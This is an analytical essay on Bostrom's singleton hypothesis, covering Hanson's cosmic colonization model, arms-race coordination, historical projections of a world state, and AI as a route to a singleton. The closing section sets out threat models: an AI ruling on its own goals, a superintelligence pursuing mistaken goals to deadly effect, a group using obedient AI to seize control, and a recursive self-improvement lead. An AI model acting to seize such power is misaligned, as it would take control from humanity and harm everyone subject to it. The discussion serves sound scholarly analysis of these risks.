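The second item on Bostrom's list is based on a mathematical model. Hanson (1998) developed it in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. He treated space as mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which uses the local resources to launch more seeds. An unoccupied oasis goes to whoever arrives first, because Hanson assumed nobody can enforce property rights in places nobody has reached, especially against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonies are independent and have varied enough values to try different strategies.

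After a long enough time, selection determines who is at the frontier. Colonists who travel more slowly are no longer there. Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number that must set out for one, on average, to survive the journey. Hanson showed that at a stable leading edge

*N* = *A*

so each colony has on average only one successful successor. Suppose that *N* were larger, and three seeds from each colony survived. Some colonists could then launch earlier, with fewer seeds, or send them farther. They would still have enough survivors to continue, they would pull ahead of the others, and their descendants would form the new frontier. This goes on until nobody has any surplus left to exchange for speed. However much a colony grows, the losses between the stars cancel it out.

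The model gives some idea of how much colonists would spend on speed and survival. If the danger per unit of distance is constant, making a seed twice as tough reduces *A* to its square root. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive, so would one tougher seed in a million, so Hanson calculated that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million tougher ones. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they too hurry after the frontier and build nothing meant to last.

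Hanson compared the colonization race to a wildfire that turns most of the easy kindling to charcoal but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In the model, most starlight and most of the mass of stars may go unused, because collecting them takes too long to benefit a colonist in a hurry. Bostrom's statement that the race would "burn up our cosmic commons" omits these unused resources. The race does consume whatever supports rapid growth, but the loss that matters for Bostrom's argument is that it leaves the settled universe to agents who want little except to keep moving.

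Bostrom also wrote that the model predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton, but Hanson did not show that much. Hanson assumed a lack of coordination and left property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies for later work, so the model does not show whether a looser arrangement than a singleton would be enough to prevent the outcome. In a later version, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behavior during a crucial era.

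Partial coordination might preserve a good deal. In a mailing-list exchange in March 1998, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested to Hanson that if large regions competed with one another, the pressure for speed might apply only at their borders and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

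The length of each jump also matters. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilization could settle the universe, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to work on. Sending probes directly to very distant targets would involve few generations and use limited resources. The study adds that this plan is not optimized for speed, so internal competition might still change it.

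A group could also compete as hard as everyone else in the short run, then turn to what it really values once it was safe from rivals. Assadi explained this argument and credited it to the researcher Carl Shulman. A probe must already carry a great deal of machinery and data, so an added instruction to build something worthwhile at the end would hardly slow it down. The plan works only if the probes eventually run out of new places to settle, the instruction survives until then, and rivals cannot take settled stars by force.

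A singleton would have its own difficulties controlling space colonization. A government on Earth could not catch a probe that had left years earlier at nearly the speed of light, so it would have to control every launch or build its rules into every probe before departure. Bostrom similarly warned in 2002 that a colonization race might be impossible to stop once it had begun. The case for a single authority on this problem is strongest at the outset, while everyone who could launch a probe still lives in one small region.

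### Agreeing before anyone has won

Bostrom's third problem is that a state, an elite group or a single person could gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He recognized that the winner might form a singleton, so a singleton does not by itself prevent this outcome. He claimed that a singleton created beforehand could distribute the benefits more equally.

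This coordination problem is unusual because the winner is delighted with the result, whereas in an arms race both sides regret it. Everyone wants to avoid the contest only if they consider it before anyone knows who will win. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten states have an equal chance of winning a prize of 100 units, and that each state's satisfaction grows with the square root of its wealth. The gamble gives each state an expected satisfaction of 0.1 × √100 = 1. An equal division gives each state 10 units and a satisfaction of √10 ≈ 3.2, so all ten should prefer to share.

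If one state's chance has risen to 60%, the gamble is worth 6 to that state, and it will refuse any share smaller than 36 units. The other nine can still accept this, since they would get about 7 units each and avoid a probable total loss. But the bargain is much less equal, and it gets worse for them as the leading state's confidence grows. The leading state must also hand over the others' shares after it has won, when nobody can force it to. A promise to share is therefore worth little unless the parties set up a way to enforce it before anyone wins.

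Forethought's *AGI and World Government* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do almost all human work. If the first AGI project might develop into a world government, the project's internal rules would determine who governs. A private company's AGI would by default be loyal either to the chief executive or to the company's governance structure, and corporate boards were not designed to control political power. Forethought therefore considered a government-led project more desirable. But a project with good internal rules is a more modest goal than a singleton formed in advance. An early singleton also would not guarantee equality, since a few governments could design one for their own benefit and it would still meet Bostrom's definition.

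### Whether anything else would work

Bostrom wrote only that these problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top level. In 1968, the biologist Garrett Hardin made a similar but firmer claim about shared resources such as pastures. According to Assadi, Hardin assumed that only the state could save them, by managing them itself or by enforcing private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later found many communities that had preserved such resources without either.

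One of Ostrom's cases was the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licenses and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that nobody's fishing interfered with anyone else's. They drew lots for starting places and then moved over one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers did the monitoring and enforcement themselves, and anyone who stayed too long at a spot would meet the colleague whose turn it was. It helped that they were few, could see one another, and had to go on living in the same town.

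States also deal with each other repeatedly, which changes the arms-race game. Let *d* be the weight that a state gives to next year compared with this year. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other arms, and then arms forever. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Arming brings 4 this year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Restraint is at least as good whenever *d* is 0.5 or more. Two states that give enough weight to the future can therefore keep the peace without an authority above them, because each can punish the other for arming.

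However, this depends on noticing violations soon enough. With *d* at 0.9, a state gains by cheating only if its rival takes seven years or more to respond. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ran a huge secret weapons program for much longer than seven years. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. If a single year of secret arming could bring permanent superiority, the cheater would get 4 every year from then on, and no degree of patience would make restraint worthwhile. Bostrom was mainly concerned with technologies that might give a state this kind of advantage.

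Treaties can add penalties that repetition does not supply. Assadi discussed a proposal by the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues that states joining an environmental treaty should first deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. Assadi thought the same could work for peace treaties. In the arms-race game, a deposit of more than 1 has the same effect as the penalty a world authority would impose. But someone must hold the money and judge whether a violation has occurred, and the threat of losing it would do little to deter a state on the verge of dominating the world.

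More generally, states find it hard to make commitments that they will keep later. Assadi took this point from the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory accordingly and avoid the fighting. But the favored country would be stronger once it held 60% of the territory and could then demand the rest, so its neighbor may prefer to fight now.

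Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals might build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without taking further orders from either side. Assadi noted that each side would have to trust software its adversary had helped to write, and cited a 2015 programming contest that showed how hard it is to trust such software. Contestants had to write a warhead inspection program that looked correct to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning entry could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a real nuclear warhead, so a country could have received credit for dismantling fakes.

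Deterrence is the obvious historical alternative to a singleton, since states with nuclear weapons have avoided nuclear war since 1945 without any authority over them. How much of this was luck is hard to know. Bostrom cited a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even. Deterrence also leaves both states in the lower right corner of the table, where both pay for arms. Its success may also depend on the weapon. Bostrom mentioned an argument by Mark Gubrud, a writer on nanotechnology and security, that molecular nanotechnology would give each side a stronger incentive than nuclear weapons did to escalate and to strike first in a crisis.

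Deterrence offers some protection against evolutionary competition. A society that nobody can profitably attack may lose ground relative to others, but it need not die out. Assadi counted a strong defensive advantage as one of three ways to escape a future shaped by competition, along with world government and strong coordination among many parties. Assadi's example was the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands. They had no treaty with anyone, but the sea protected them from farming peoples until advances in technology let ships reach them.

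Assadi used these three escapes to derive a minimum probability that competition will decide the future. He multiplied the chance that there is no world government by the chance that coordination fails without one, and by the chance that defense is not strong enough if both are missing. Anyone who puts each of these at 50% must accept a probability of at least 12.5%. The formula shows how confident one must be in at least one of the escapes to dismiss the danger, but it does not favor a singleton over the alternatives.

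The most ambitious alternative is governance by many overlapping bodies, each with authority over one kind of problem. Separate treaties and agencies already deal with ozone, nuclear materials and civil aviation. Assadi pointed out that the internet routes traffic between many networks although no central authority can compel them by force. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* makes a related case against an AGI singleton. It treats civilization as a superintelligence already aligned with human interests, and suggests that effort spent on building a well-behaved singleton could go toward a system with many centers instead. Such a system is less exposed than a singleton to total failure, because one body can go bad without bringing down the others.

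The best reply on Bostrom's side is that these arrangements work where the great powers have little objection to complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot force the country to stop. Network operators follow the internet's routing rules largely because ignoring them would cut off their own networks. But a state that abandons restraint in an arms race, or a colony that refuses to pay for other people's hobbies, gains by leaving. An overlapping system can stop such a state or colony only if enough members act together when acting is dangerous.

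The claim that only a single top authority can solve arms races seems too strong. Inspections, deposits and the prospect of retaliation can penalize breaking an agreement, at least for weapons that are slow to build and hard to hide. The claim is more persuasive for evolutionary competition, where an agreement would have to cover every serious competitor and last about as long as the competition did. The number of competitors and how they would behave are less certain. Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), called a world of many competing AI systems "still fairly underexplored" compared with one dominated by a single system.

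Some of the disagreement is also about words. Assadi admitted that the line between world government and strong coordination may be fuzzy, and was unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, the loose constitution in force from 1781 to 1789. A worldwide confederation could raise the same doubt. Ostrom's followers could fairly call it a success for governing without a single authority, even if it met Bostrom's broader 2014 definition of a singleton.

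## The argument that history tends toward a singleton

A singleton might be the only way to solve some of humanity's coordination problems and still never exist. The last section of *What is a Singleton?* gives Bostrom's reasons for expecting one. He judged the hypothesis "more likely true than not" but called it an open question, and he did not say how much weight he gave each reason.

Bostrom first argued from a historical trend. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and states have since formed regional alliances and international organizations. He argued that if this trend continues, it leads to a singleton. His other reasons do not depend on the trend. New technologies could make it easier to govern everyone from one place, or could give one group a lead that no one else can overcome. Support for a singleton could also grow as the problems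 that require one become more obvious, and a catastrophe could speed this up. He added that a singleton might be permanently stable once it formed, although the hypothesis would be true even if one lasted only a century.

### Counting independent communities

Bostrom gave no figures for the historical trend, but the anthropologist Robert Carneiro did. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, more than at any other time. Most were single villages. Villages kept growing and splitting after that, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones formed, and by his count only 193 units remained. According to the political scientist Rein Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the number peaked at 600,000 in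 about 1000 BC and projected that it would fall to one by about 2300.

Nobody recorded these villages at the time, so both figures for the peak are rough. A steady decline would also give a much later date than 2300. If the number of units fell at a constant rate from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 193 in AD 2005, it halved about every 260 years. At that rate, it would reach one shortly before AD 4000. By 2005 Carneiro was less precise about the date. He called the trend toward a world state irresistible, but said that one would take hundreds of years to develop, and maybe thousands.

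Carneiro's explanation of the trend is more useful than his date. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose farming was more productive than the Inca's. Yet the Kuikuru lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca had an empire of some ten million, so a food surplus could not be enough to create a state. Both regions had wars, but in Amazonia a defeated village could move away and plant its crops elsewhere. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, and once the valleys were full, the losers had to stay and submit. The winners became chiefs of several villages, and stronger chiefs conquered weaker ones until some valleys had a single ruler.

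The whole Earth now resembles one of those valleys, since a defeated country has no empty land to move to. This is a reason to expect further unification only if the strong can still conquer the weak. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader even while losing the war, and no great power has tried to annex another since 1945. Carneiro gave little reason to expect peaceful unification, because he held that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. Settlements in space might also give the losers somewhere to go again, as they had in Amazonia.

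### Measuring the size of states

A simple count of states treats Tuvalu and China as equals. Taagepera avoided this by calculating an "effective number" of states, which gives large ones more weight:

*N* = *A*² / Σ*A*ᵢ²

Here *A* is the world's total land area, excluding Antarctica, and *A*ᵢ is the area of each state. *N* would be 3 if three states of equal size divided the land, or if four states held 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of it. Very small states barely affect the result, which is convenient because historians know little about most small states of the past.

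Taagepera found that the effective number by area fell from perhaps a million 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995. The decline fits a curve that halves about every 365 years and reaches one in about AD 3800. Using population instead of area gives a slower decline and a date of about 4300, and a model that combines the two gives about 4000. Actual values for area differ from the curve by up to a factor of ten, so a world state could come much earlier or later. Taagepera still thought one was highly unlikely to appear, even briefly, in the next six centuries.

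The fall was uneven. The largest states grew suddenly in about 3000 BC, when the first Egyptian kingdoms formed. They grew again in about 600 BC, when Persian rulers learned to delegate power to governors without letting them become independent princes, partly by carrying messages faster through relay stations. A third jump began some time after 1600, with the magnetic compass and later the telegraph.

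The effective number by area rose from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 19 in 1990 and 24 after the Soviet Union broke up. This rise does not refute the trend, because Taagepera's curve gives about 29 for 1995. Even after the empires had fallen, the world was slightly more concentrated than the curve predicts.

The population figures are less favorable to Bostrom's argument. The curve gives about 6 for 1995, but the actual value was 15. Taagepera found that this number had already fallen to about 5 by AD 100 and had shown no lasting decline since. So for most of the past 1,900 years, states grew in area without bringing people under fewer governments. Much of the land later empires gained was nearly empty, such as the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Taagepera pointed out that no wasteland is left to absorb except Antarctica, so any new record must come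 at another state's expense. Population seems the better measure for Bostrom's purpose, because a singleton would have to coordinate people.

Other researchers have made similar projections. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) fitted a curve to the political integration of 289 archaeological cases covering 12,000 years in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) combined several measures in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, a chapter of *More People, Fewer States*, which updates Taagepera's data. Taagepera also described two older attempts, one by Raoul Naroll, who studied past empires, and one by Louis Marano, who extended the growth of the largest empire until it covered all the land.

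| Researcher | Year | Projected date of a world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll | 1967 | even odds by 2200 |
| Marano | 1973 | about 3500 |
| Carneiro | 1978 | about 2300 |
| Taagepera | 1997 | about 4000 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | 2004 | by 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | 2024 | about 4600 |

The three projections made before the Soviet Union collapsed give earlier dates than the three made afterwards. Naroll had assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, and within 25 years there was none. In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, another chapter of the 2024 book, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) advised people who fear or hope that the United Nations will become a world government not to expect this soon. They thought a single world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

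These dates are for a world state, which is not quite what Bostrom predicted. If one state held 95% of the land, the effective number of states would be about 1.1, but the world would still not be a singleton if the remaining 5% belonged to a country with nuclear missiles. Conversely, a singleton could leave all 193 states in place. The last items in Bostrom's series also differ from the earlier ones, because international organizations have left their members' armies alone, whereas nation states took away the private armies of the lords and cities they absorbed.

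### Why the number of states has grown

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. These figures exaggerate the increase in independent countries, because Sweden, Switzerland and several others already existed but were not founding members. Most of the new members, though, are countries that formed when colonies gained independence or when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

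*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of settlements and states since the Bronze Age, treats decolonization as masking the long trend rather than ending it. It cites as evidence the rise of international organizations and the succession of leading powers from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, each larger than the last. But a larger leading power can govern less of the world. By Taagepera's figures, the British Empire governed about a quarter of the world's land at its peak, while the United States, though a larger country than Britain, governs about 7% and has to persuade or pressure the rest.

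Economists have offered a reason why states might stop growing. In *The Size of Nations* (2003), Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore argued that a large country can spread the cost of its army, courts and roads over more taxpayers, but has to impose the same policies on people who want different things. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two effects balance. Let *n* be a country's population in millions:

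cost per person = *F*/*n* + *cn*

The first term is each person's share of the fixed costs of government. The second is the burden of living under policies made for a larger and more varied population. Their sum is lowest when *n* is the square root of *F*/*c*. If *F* is 1,600 and *c* is 1, the best size is 40 million people, so a world of 8 billion would have about 200 countries. If *F* falls to 400, the best size is 20 million and the number of countries doubles.

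Free trade and peace have much the same effect as a fall in *F*. A small country that can sell its goods abroad does not need a large home market, and one with peaceful neighbors does not need a large army. Alesina and Spolaore also expected democracy to produce more states, since dictators can hold together populations that would vote to separate. If they are right, the size of states depends on costs that can rise or fall, so it has no inherent trend.

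But the model does not rule out a singleton. It deals mainly with services that a country can provide for its own people, which do not include protection from a worldwide plague. Countries can also become smaller while handing some decisions to a larger body. Czechoslovakia split into two states in 1993, and both joined the European Union in 2004. The European Union's open market and shared rules make it easier to be a small country, so states may have multiplied and international organizations grown for some of the same reasons. Bostrom's argument depends on those organizations acquiring powers that their members cannot take back, and none has acquired such powers in matters of war.

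### Wright's account of cooperation

Bostrom cited *Nonzero* (1999), a book by the journalist Robert Wright, as his source for the trend. Its title refers to non-zero-sum games, in which all the players can gain or all can lose. Radical Middle, a political newsletter, quotes Wright's description of a pattern throughout history in which a new technology makes a richer kind of cooperation possible and people then develop social structures to take advantage of it. *A Cosmic History of Globalization* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons 2001) presents a 2001 talk in which Wright gave the example of the Shoshone, a Native American people who hunted rabbits with large nets. The nets required people to divide the work, which made a loosely organized society a little more complex.

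This gives the trend a cause other than conquest, one that could still operate between countries with nuclear weapons. For example, Wright thought that states would have to give up some sovereignty to deal with global warming. He did not think the outcome was certain. *Game theory and human destiny* (Rule, 2008) quotes a description of the book that calls today's interdependent world "not quite inevitable" but "so probable as to inspire wonder". Wright's best evidence is that people in widely separated places independently made some of the same advances, including agriculture, which would be surprising if history were a series of accidents.

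But agriculture could begin several times because there were separate populations to try it. There is only one world to unify, so nobody can check whether worlds usually end up unified. Wright's own account also relies heavily on conflict, since a common enemy gives the members of a society a reason to cooperate. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* describes a theory that gives war an even larger role, in which complex societies evolve because they defeat simpler ones. A society that includes everybody has no outside enemy, so shared dangers would have to take the enemy's place, and so far they have been less effective at getting people to cooperate. The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in 2015, lets every country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it.

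In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, an admiring review of Wright's book, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama raised a different difficulty. Most games have several stable outcomes, and the players may settle on a bad one. A dictatorship and a constitutional democracy can both provide public order, but people care a great deal which one they live under. Societies can also stay stuck in a bad outcome for a very long time. Fukuyama mentioned that some economists think this happened to China for most of a thousand years. He thought humanity might eventually reach planetary government, but only after nuclear war, environmental collapse and devastating epidemics, and perhaps as a giant police state.

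Wright's prediction also falls short of a singleton. According to Fukuyama, Wright thought global governance could take many forms, including existing bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, and was not arguing for a world government. A world with a hundred such bodies could be highly cooperative and still have no single decision-maker at the top. *Nonzero* therefore supports Bostrom's claim of a trend toward higher levels of organization better than it supports his claim that the trend ends in a singleton.

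### Wendt's inevitable world state

Alexander Wendt, a leading theorist of international relations, made the strongest claim of this kind. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. He guessed that one would emerge within 100 to 200 years, but put a question mark after the figure and said his argument did not depend on it.

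Wendt objected that extrapolating from past regularities cannot show that anything is inevitable, because the regularities hold only as long as the conditions behind them do. He argued instead that the international system develops toward an end state, much as a puppy grows into a dog without intending to. In his account, people and groups struggle to be recognized as equals with a standing of their own. States without a common superior also fear one another, so they develop ever more powerful weapons. As war becomes more destructive, refusing others recognition becomes too dangerous. The system passes from a collection of states to a society of states with some common rules, then to a world society, then to collective security, in which all defend each, and finally to a world state. Every stage before the last is unstable because some people or states still lack secure recognition.

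Wendt used the same argument to explain why two earlier philosophers had expected something else. Immanuel Kant predicted a peaceful federation of republics and rejected a world state, partly because eighteenth-century technology could not have sustained one. G. W. F. Hegel thought that the struggle for recognition would unite individuals into states but leave the states separate. Neither foresaw how destructive war would become, or how large a territory one government could administer.

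Wendt's account explains why states might eventually accept a common authority without anyone conquering them, which Carneiro thought impossible. It is much less persuasive as proof that they inevitably will. We know that puppies become dogs because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen an international system mature. Wendt allowed that disease or death can stop an animal from maturing, and a nuclear war could likewise stop the process he describes, because the weapons that are supposed to drive states together might kill everyone first. He also set no deadline, so no delay could count against the theory.

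Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected from within Wendt's own school, constructivism, which holds that relations between states depend on ideas and choices that people can change. Shannon argued that on this view a world state is possible but not guaranteed, because history can move backward as well as forward. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* makes the related objection that early choices restrict later ones, so the outcome depends on the path taken. For example, amending the United Nations Charter requires the consent of all five states that hold a veto, so a decision made in 1945 still blocks the most direct way to turn the organization into a stronger one.

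### Technologies that help and hinder

Bostrom listed several technologies that might make a singleton easier to create: better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communication and artificial intelligence. The historical evidence for his view is strongest for communication. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (2024), the opening chapter of Taagepera and Nemčok's book, divides past empires into runner, rider and engineer empires according to how their messages travelled, and each increase in speed allowed larger empires.

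Faster communication can add little more, however, because a message already crosses the planet in a fraction of a second. The British Empire also broke up when communication was better than ever. Rulers now receive more messages than they can read, so further gains would have to come from interpreting information or checking whether people obey. This may be why surveillance and artificial intelligence matter more to Bostrom's case than faster communication would.

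Lie detection could make a singleton easier to build, because a world government could use it to find plotters. But it may also make a singleton less necessary. Rival states could use it to question one another's generals about secret weapons, and if they could trust the answers, they could keep arms treaties without a higher authority.

Bostrom thought that cryptography could hinder a singleton that relies on strong central control, especially as more of life and business moves online. Encryption could protect rebels' messages and hide income from a tax collector. It would be less of an obstacle to a singleton based on shared values, whose members would have less to hide from one another.

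### Demand for a singleton and the effect of catastrophe

Bostrom's argument from demand requires that a singleton be necessary to solve the problems and that the problems become more noticeable over time. He recognized that people might also resist a singleton, and called their resistance enlightened if the costs and risks of creating one outweighed its benefits. Wright's book met some resistance of this kind when a review from the Independent Institute, a free-market research organization, mocked its chapter on supranational powers as a plan for global tyranny.

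Bostrom thought a catastrophe, such as a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, could speed up the growth of support for a singleton. As evidence he cited the League of Nations and the United Nations, which each grew directly out of a world war and which he called the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government.

The anthropologist Robert Bates Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, saw the two organizations as a possible new form of political evolution, in which fear of another war leads states to voluntarily give up a little autonomy. He found a strong correlation between voluntary federation and population density. But he had only 11 observations, one for each decade, and any two things that both grew during the twentieth century would tend to be correlated in such data.

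The history of the League of Nations shows that even a catastrophe may do little to unite countries. After the First World War killed millions of people, the American president helped design the League to prevent another such war, but the United States Senate refused to let the country join. Most of the League's important decisions required unanimity. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League condemned the action, and Japan left the organization. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted trade with Italy but kept selling it oil.

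After a second and worse war, the founders of the United Nations gave the Security Council authority to order military action, subject to the veto. The Charter called for members to make forces available to the Council, but they never made the necessary agreements. The wars persuaded governments that they needed a common institution but also left them unwilling to trust one another with the power to command it.

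The Baruch Plan is a more demanding test, because it would have given a world authority real control over one technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier and presidential adviser, proposed that an international body own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb. The body would also inspect other facilities, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. At the end of the year ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan and none against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

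Conditions for an agreement will rarely be better. The worst war in history had just ended, everyone had seen what the new weapon did to two cities, and only one country had it. But whichever side moved first would have been exposed. If the United States had disarmed before inspections began, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb in secret. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory first, it would have revealed its military sites to the only nuclear power while giving up its own chance to build a bomb. Some historians doubt that Washington expected Moscow to accept, in which case the episode is weaker evidence of what a sincere offer might achieve.

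The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until August 1949, did not produce a singleton either, although a larger lead might have. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. Governments seem to respond to catastrophe by creating institutions while keeping control of their weapons. Similarly, after the pandemic that began in 2019 killed millions, members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement in 2025 that gives the organization no power to overrule a government.

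A worse disaster might have a different effect, but it is hard to predict which. A nuclear war might convince the survivors that they needed a single government, or it might destroy the communications and industry such a government would need.

### Whether Bostrom can trust this trend

Bostrom's reliance on a historical trend is surprising, because he had warned against assuming that evolution will keep producing higher forms of life. In his 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, he repeats that warning but also extrapolates from the growth of political units to a singleton.

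The two positions are compatible, because someone can expect political units to keep growing and still doubt that the result will be good. Bostrom's point that observers exist only where evolution has produced intelligent life also applies less to politics, since people could have studied history even if the world still consisted of small kingdoms.

Bostrom expected evolution to change direction once minds could copy and redesign themselves, because its conditions would change. The conditions behind political growth have changed too, since nuclear weapons have made conquest far more dangerous. To be consistent, Bostrom should ask whether the causes of the political trend still operate, as he did for evolution, but the short passage in *What is a Singleton?* does not address this. He was more cautious in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which describes the same growth from tribes to empires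 and the European Union but calls a singleton only "one possibility" and existing global governance very partial and limited.

If competition between societies produced the trend, Bostrom's fears about competition also apply to the resulting singleton. It would be the most successful competitor after many centuries of competition, and the trend is no reason to think that it would be a good singleton.

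### How much depends on the word "eventually"

Bostrom's verdict is easier to defend than the projected dates suggest, because his hypothesis has no deadline. Even an unlikely event becomes likely if it has enough chances to happen. The hypothesis can fail only if something removes those chances first. For example, humanity could die out, or independent colonies could spread so far that no agency could ever control them all.

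Suppose, with invented figures, that in each century there is a 5% chance that a singleton forms, a 2% chance of extinction and a 3% chance that colonies spread beyond control. The probability that a singleton forms before either of the others happens is

5 / (5 + 2 + 3) = 50%

If all three chances were half as large, the wait would be longer but the answer would still be 50%. If only the chance of a singleton fell, to 1% a century, the answer would drop to about 17%. The answer depends on how likely a singleton is compared with the alternatives, and a curve showing the size of past empires contains no information about extinction or space travel.

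The slow pace of the historical trend therefore counts against the argument. Most of the recent projections put a world state about two thousand years away or more. If people can settle other planets within a few centuries, independent colonies could exist long before Earth unites, and a united Earth would then not be a singleton. Bostrom's conclusion depends on something faster than the trend, and the most likely candidate on his list is a technological breakthrough that lets one group overtake all the others.

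## Artificial intelligence as a route to a singleton

Artificial intelligence could lead to a singleton in three ways. An AI system could become the supreme agency itself, but it would need its own goals and the power to pursue them against opposition. A person, company or state could use AI systems to take control of everyone else, and those systems would only have to obey. Or states could negotiate a common order, without any one of them winning, and rely on AI to check that all of them keep to it. They would have to be able to trust the AI.

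### Ruler, instrument and inspector

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom described both machines that rule and machines that obey people, mostly as disasters. He called these cases "shrieks", futures in which humanity develops into something greater but realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. An upload that has made itself superintelligent might remake the world to suit one egoistical person. A superintelligence might carry out faulty goals its programmers gave it by mistake. A small group might control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and use it to set up a repressive world government that reflects only the group's values. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom illustrated faulty goals with a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked.

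A superintelligence could come to rule by following orders. If a dictator told it to preserve the regime's laws forever and then died, it would go on enforcing them with no human in authority over it.

Bostrom wrote less about AI as an inspector, beyond including AI in his 2005 list of technologies that might help a singleton form. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described something closer to this role in a 2007 talk, which a reader transcribed in the comments on Katja Grace's summary of *Superintelligence*. Omohundro imagined many AI systems and people living under a shared constitution. People probably could not monitor machines that think much faster than they do, so the machines would monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping violators. Under Bostrom's broad definition, a constitution that bound everyone and was reliably enforced could itself be a singleton.

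### How a head start could grow

A dictator or a rogue machine would have to get ahead of everyone else and stay there. In 2005 Bostrom called a singleton a plausible outcome of many scenarios in which a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology gives one agency a "decisive lead". The agency could then keep others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. It could do this without governing anyone closely, perhaps just by stopping its rivals from building the few machines that could threaten it.

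In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He also separated the question of whether one project will gain this advantage from the question of whether that project will use it to form a singleton. The earlier paper had treated these as one question.

AI might open an unusually large gap because AI research is work that AI can do. A project whose system speeds up its research gets a better system sooner, and the better system speeds up the research again. Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". The AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a critical review of Bostrom's book of the same name, quoted it at length. Computers were doubling in speed every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that machines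 as capable as people take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

At that point the speed would be infinite, which no real machine could achieve. Yudkowsky predicted all this for 2021, and he has since repudiated parts of the essay. Progress also depends on more than thinking speed, because a chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think.

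The sum still shows how feedback can magnify a head start. In this model, a machine's speed after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*) times its original speed. Suppose an identical project runs six months behind. When the leader has doubled its original speed, it is 25% faster than the follower. At eight times its original speed, it is twice as fast as the follower, and at forty times, it is six times as fast. The follower repeats each of the leader's steps exactly six months later, but the gap in speed keeps growing. Bostrom similarly argued that a project that starts just behind the leader could be far inferior by the time the leader reaches superintelligence.

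Steady exponential growth is less dramatic, because the ratio between the two projects stays constant. If capability doubles every *D* months and one project is *L* months ahead on the same curve, then

ratio = 2^(*L*/*D*)

The following table is an illustration for a lead of six months.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| year | about 1.4 |
| three months | 4 |
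| two weeks | about 8,000 |

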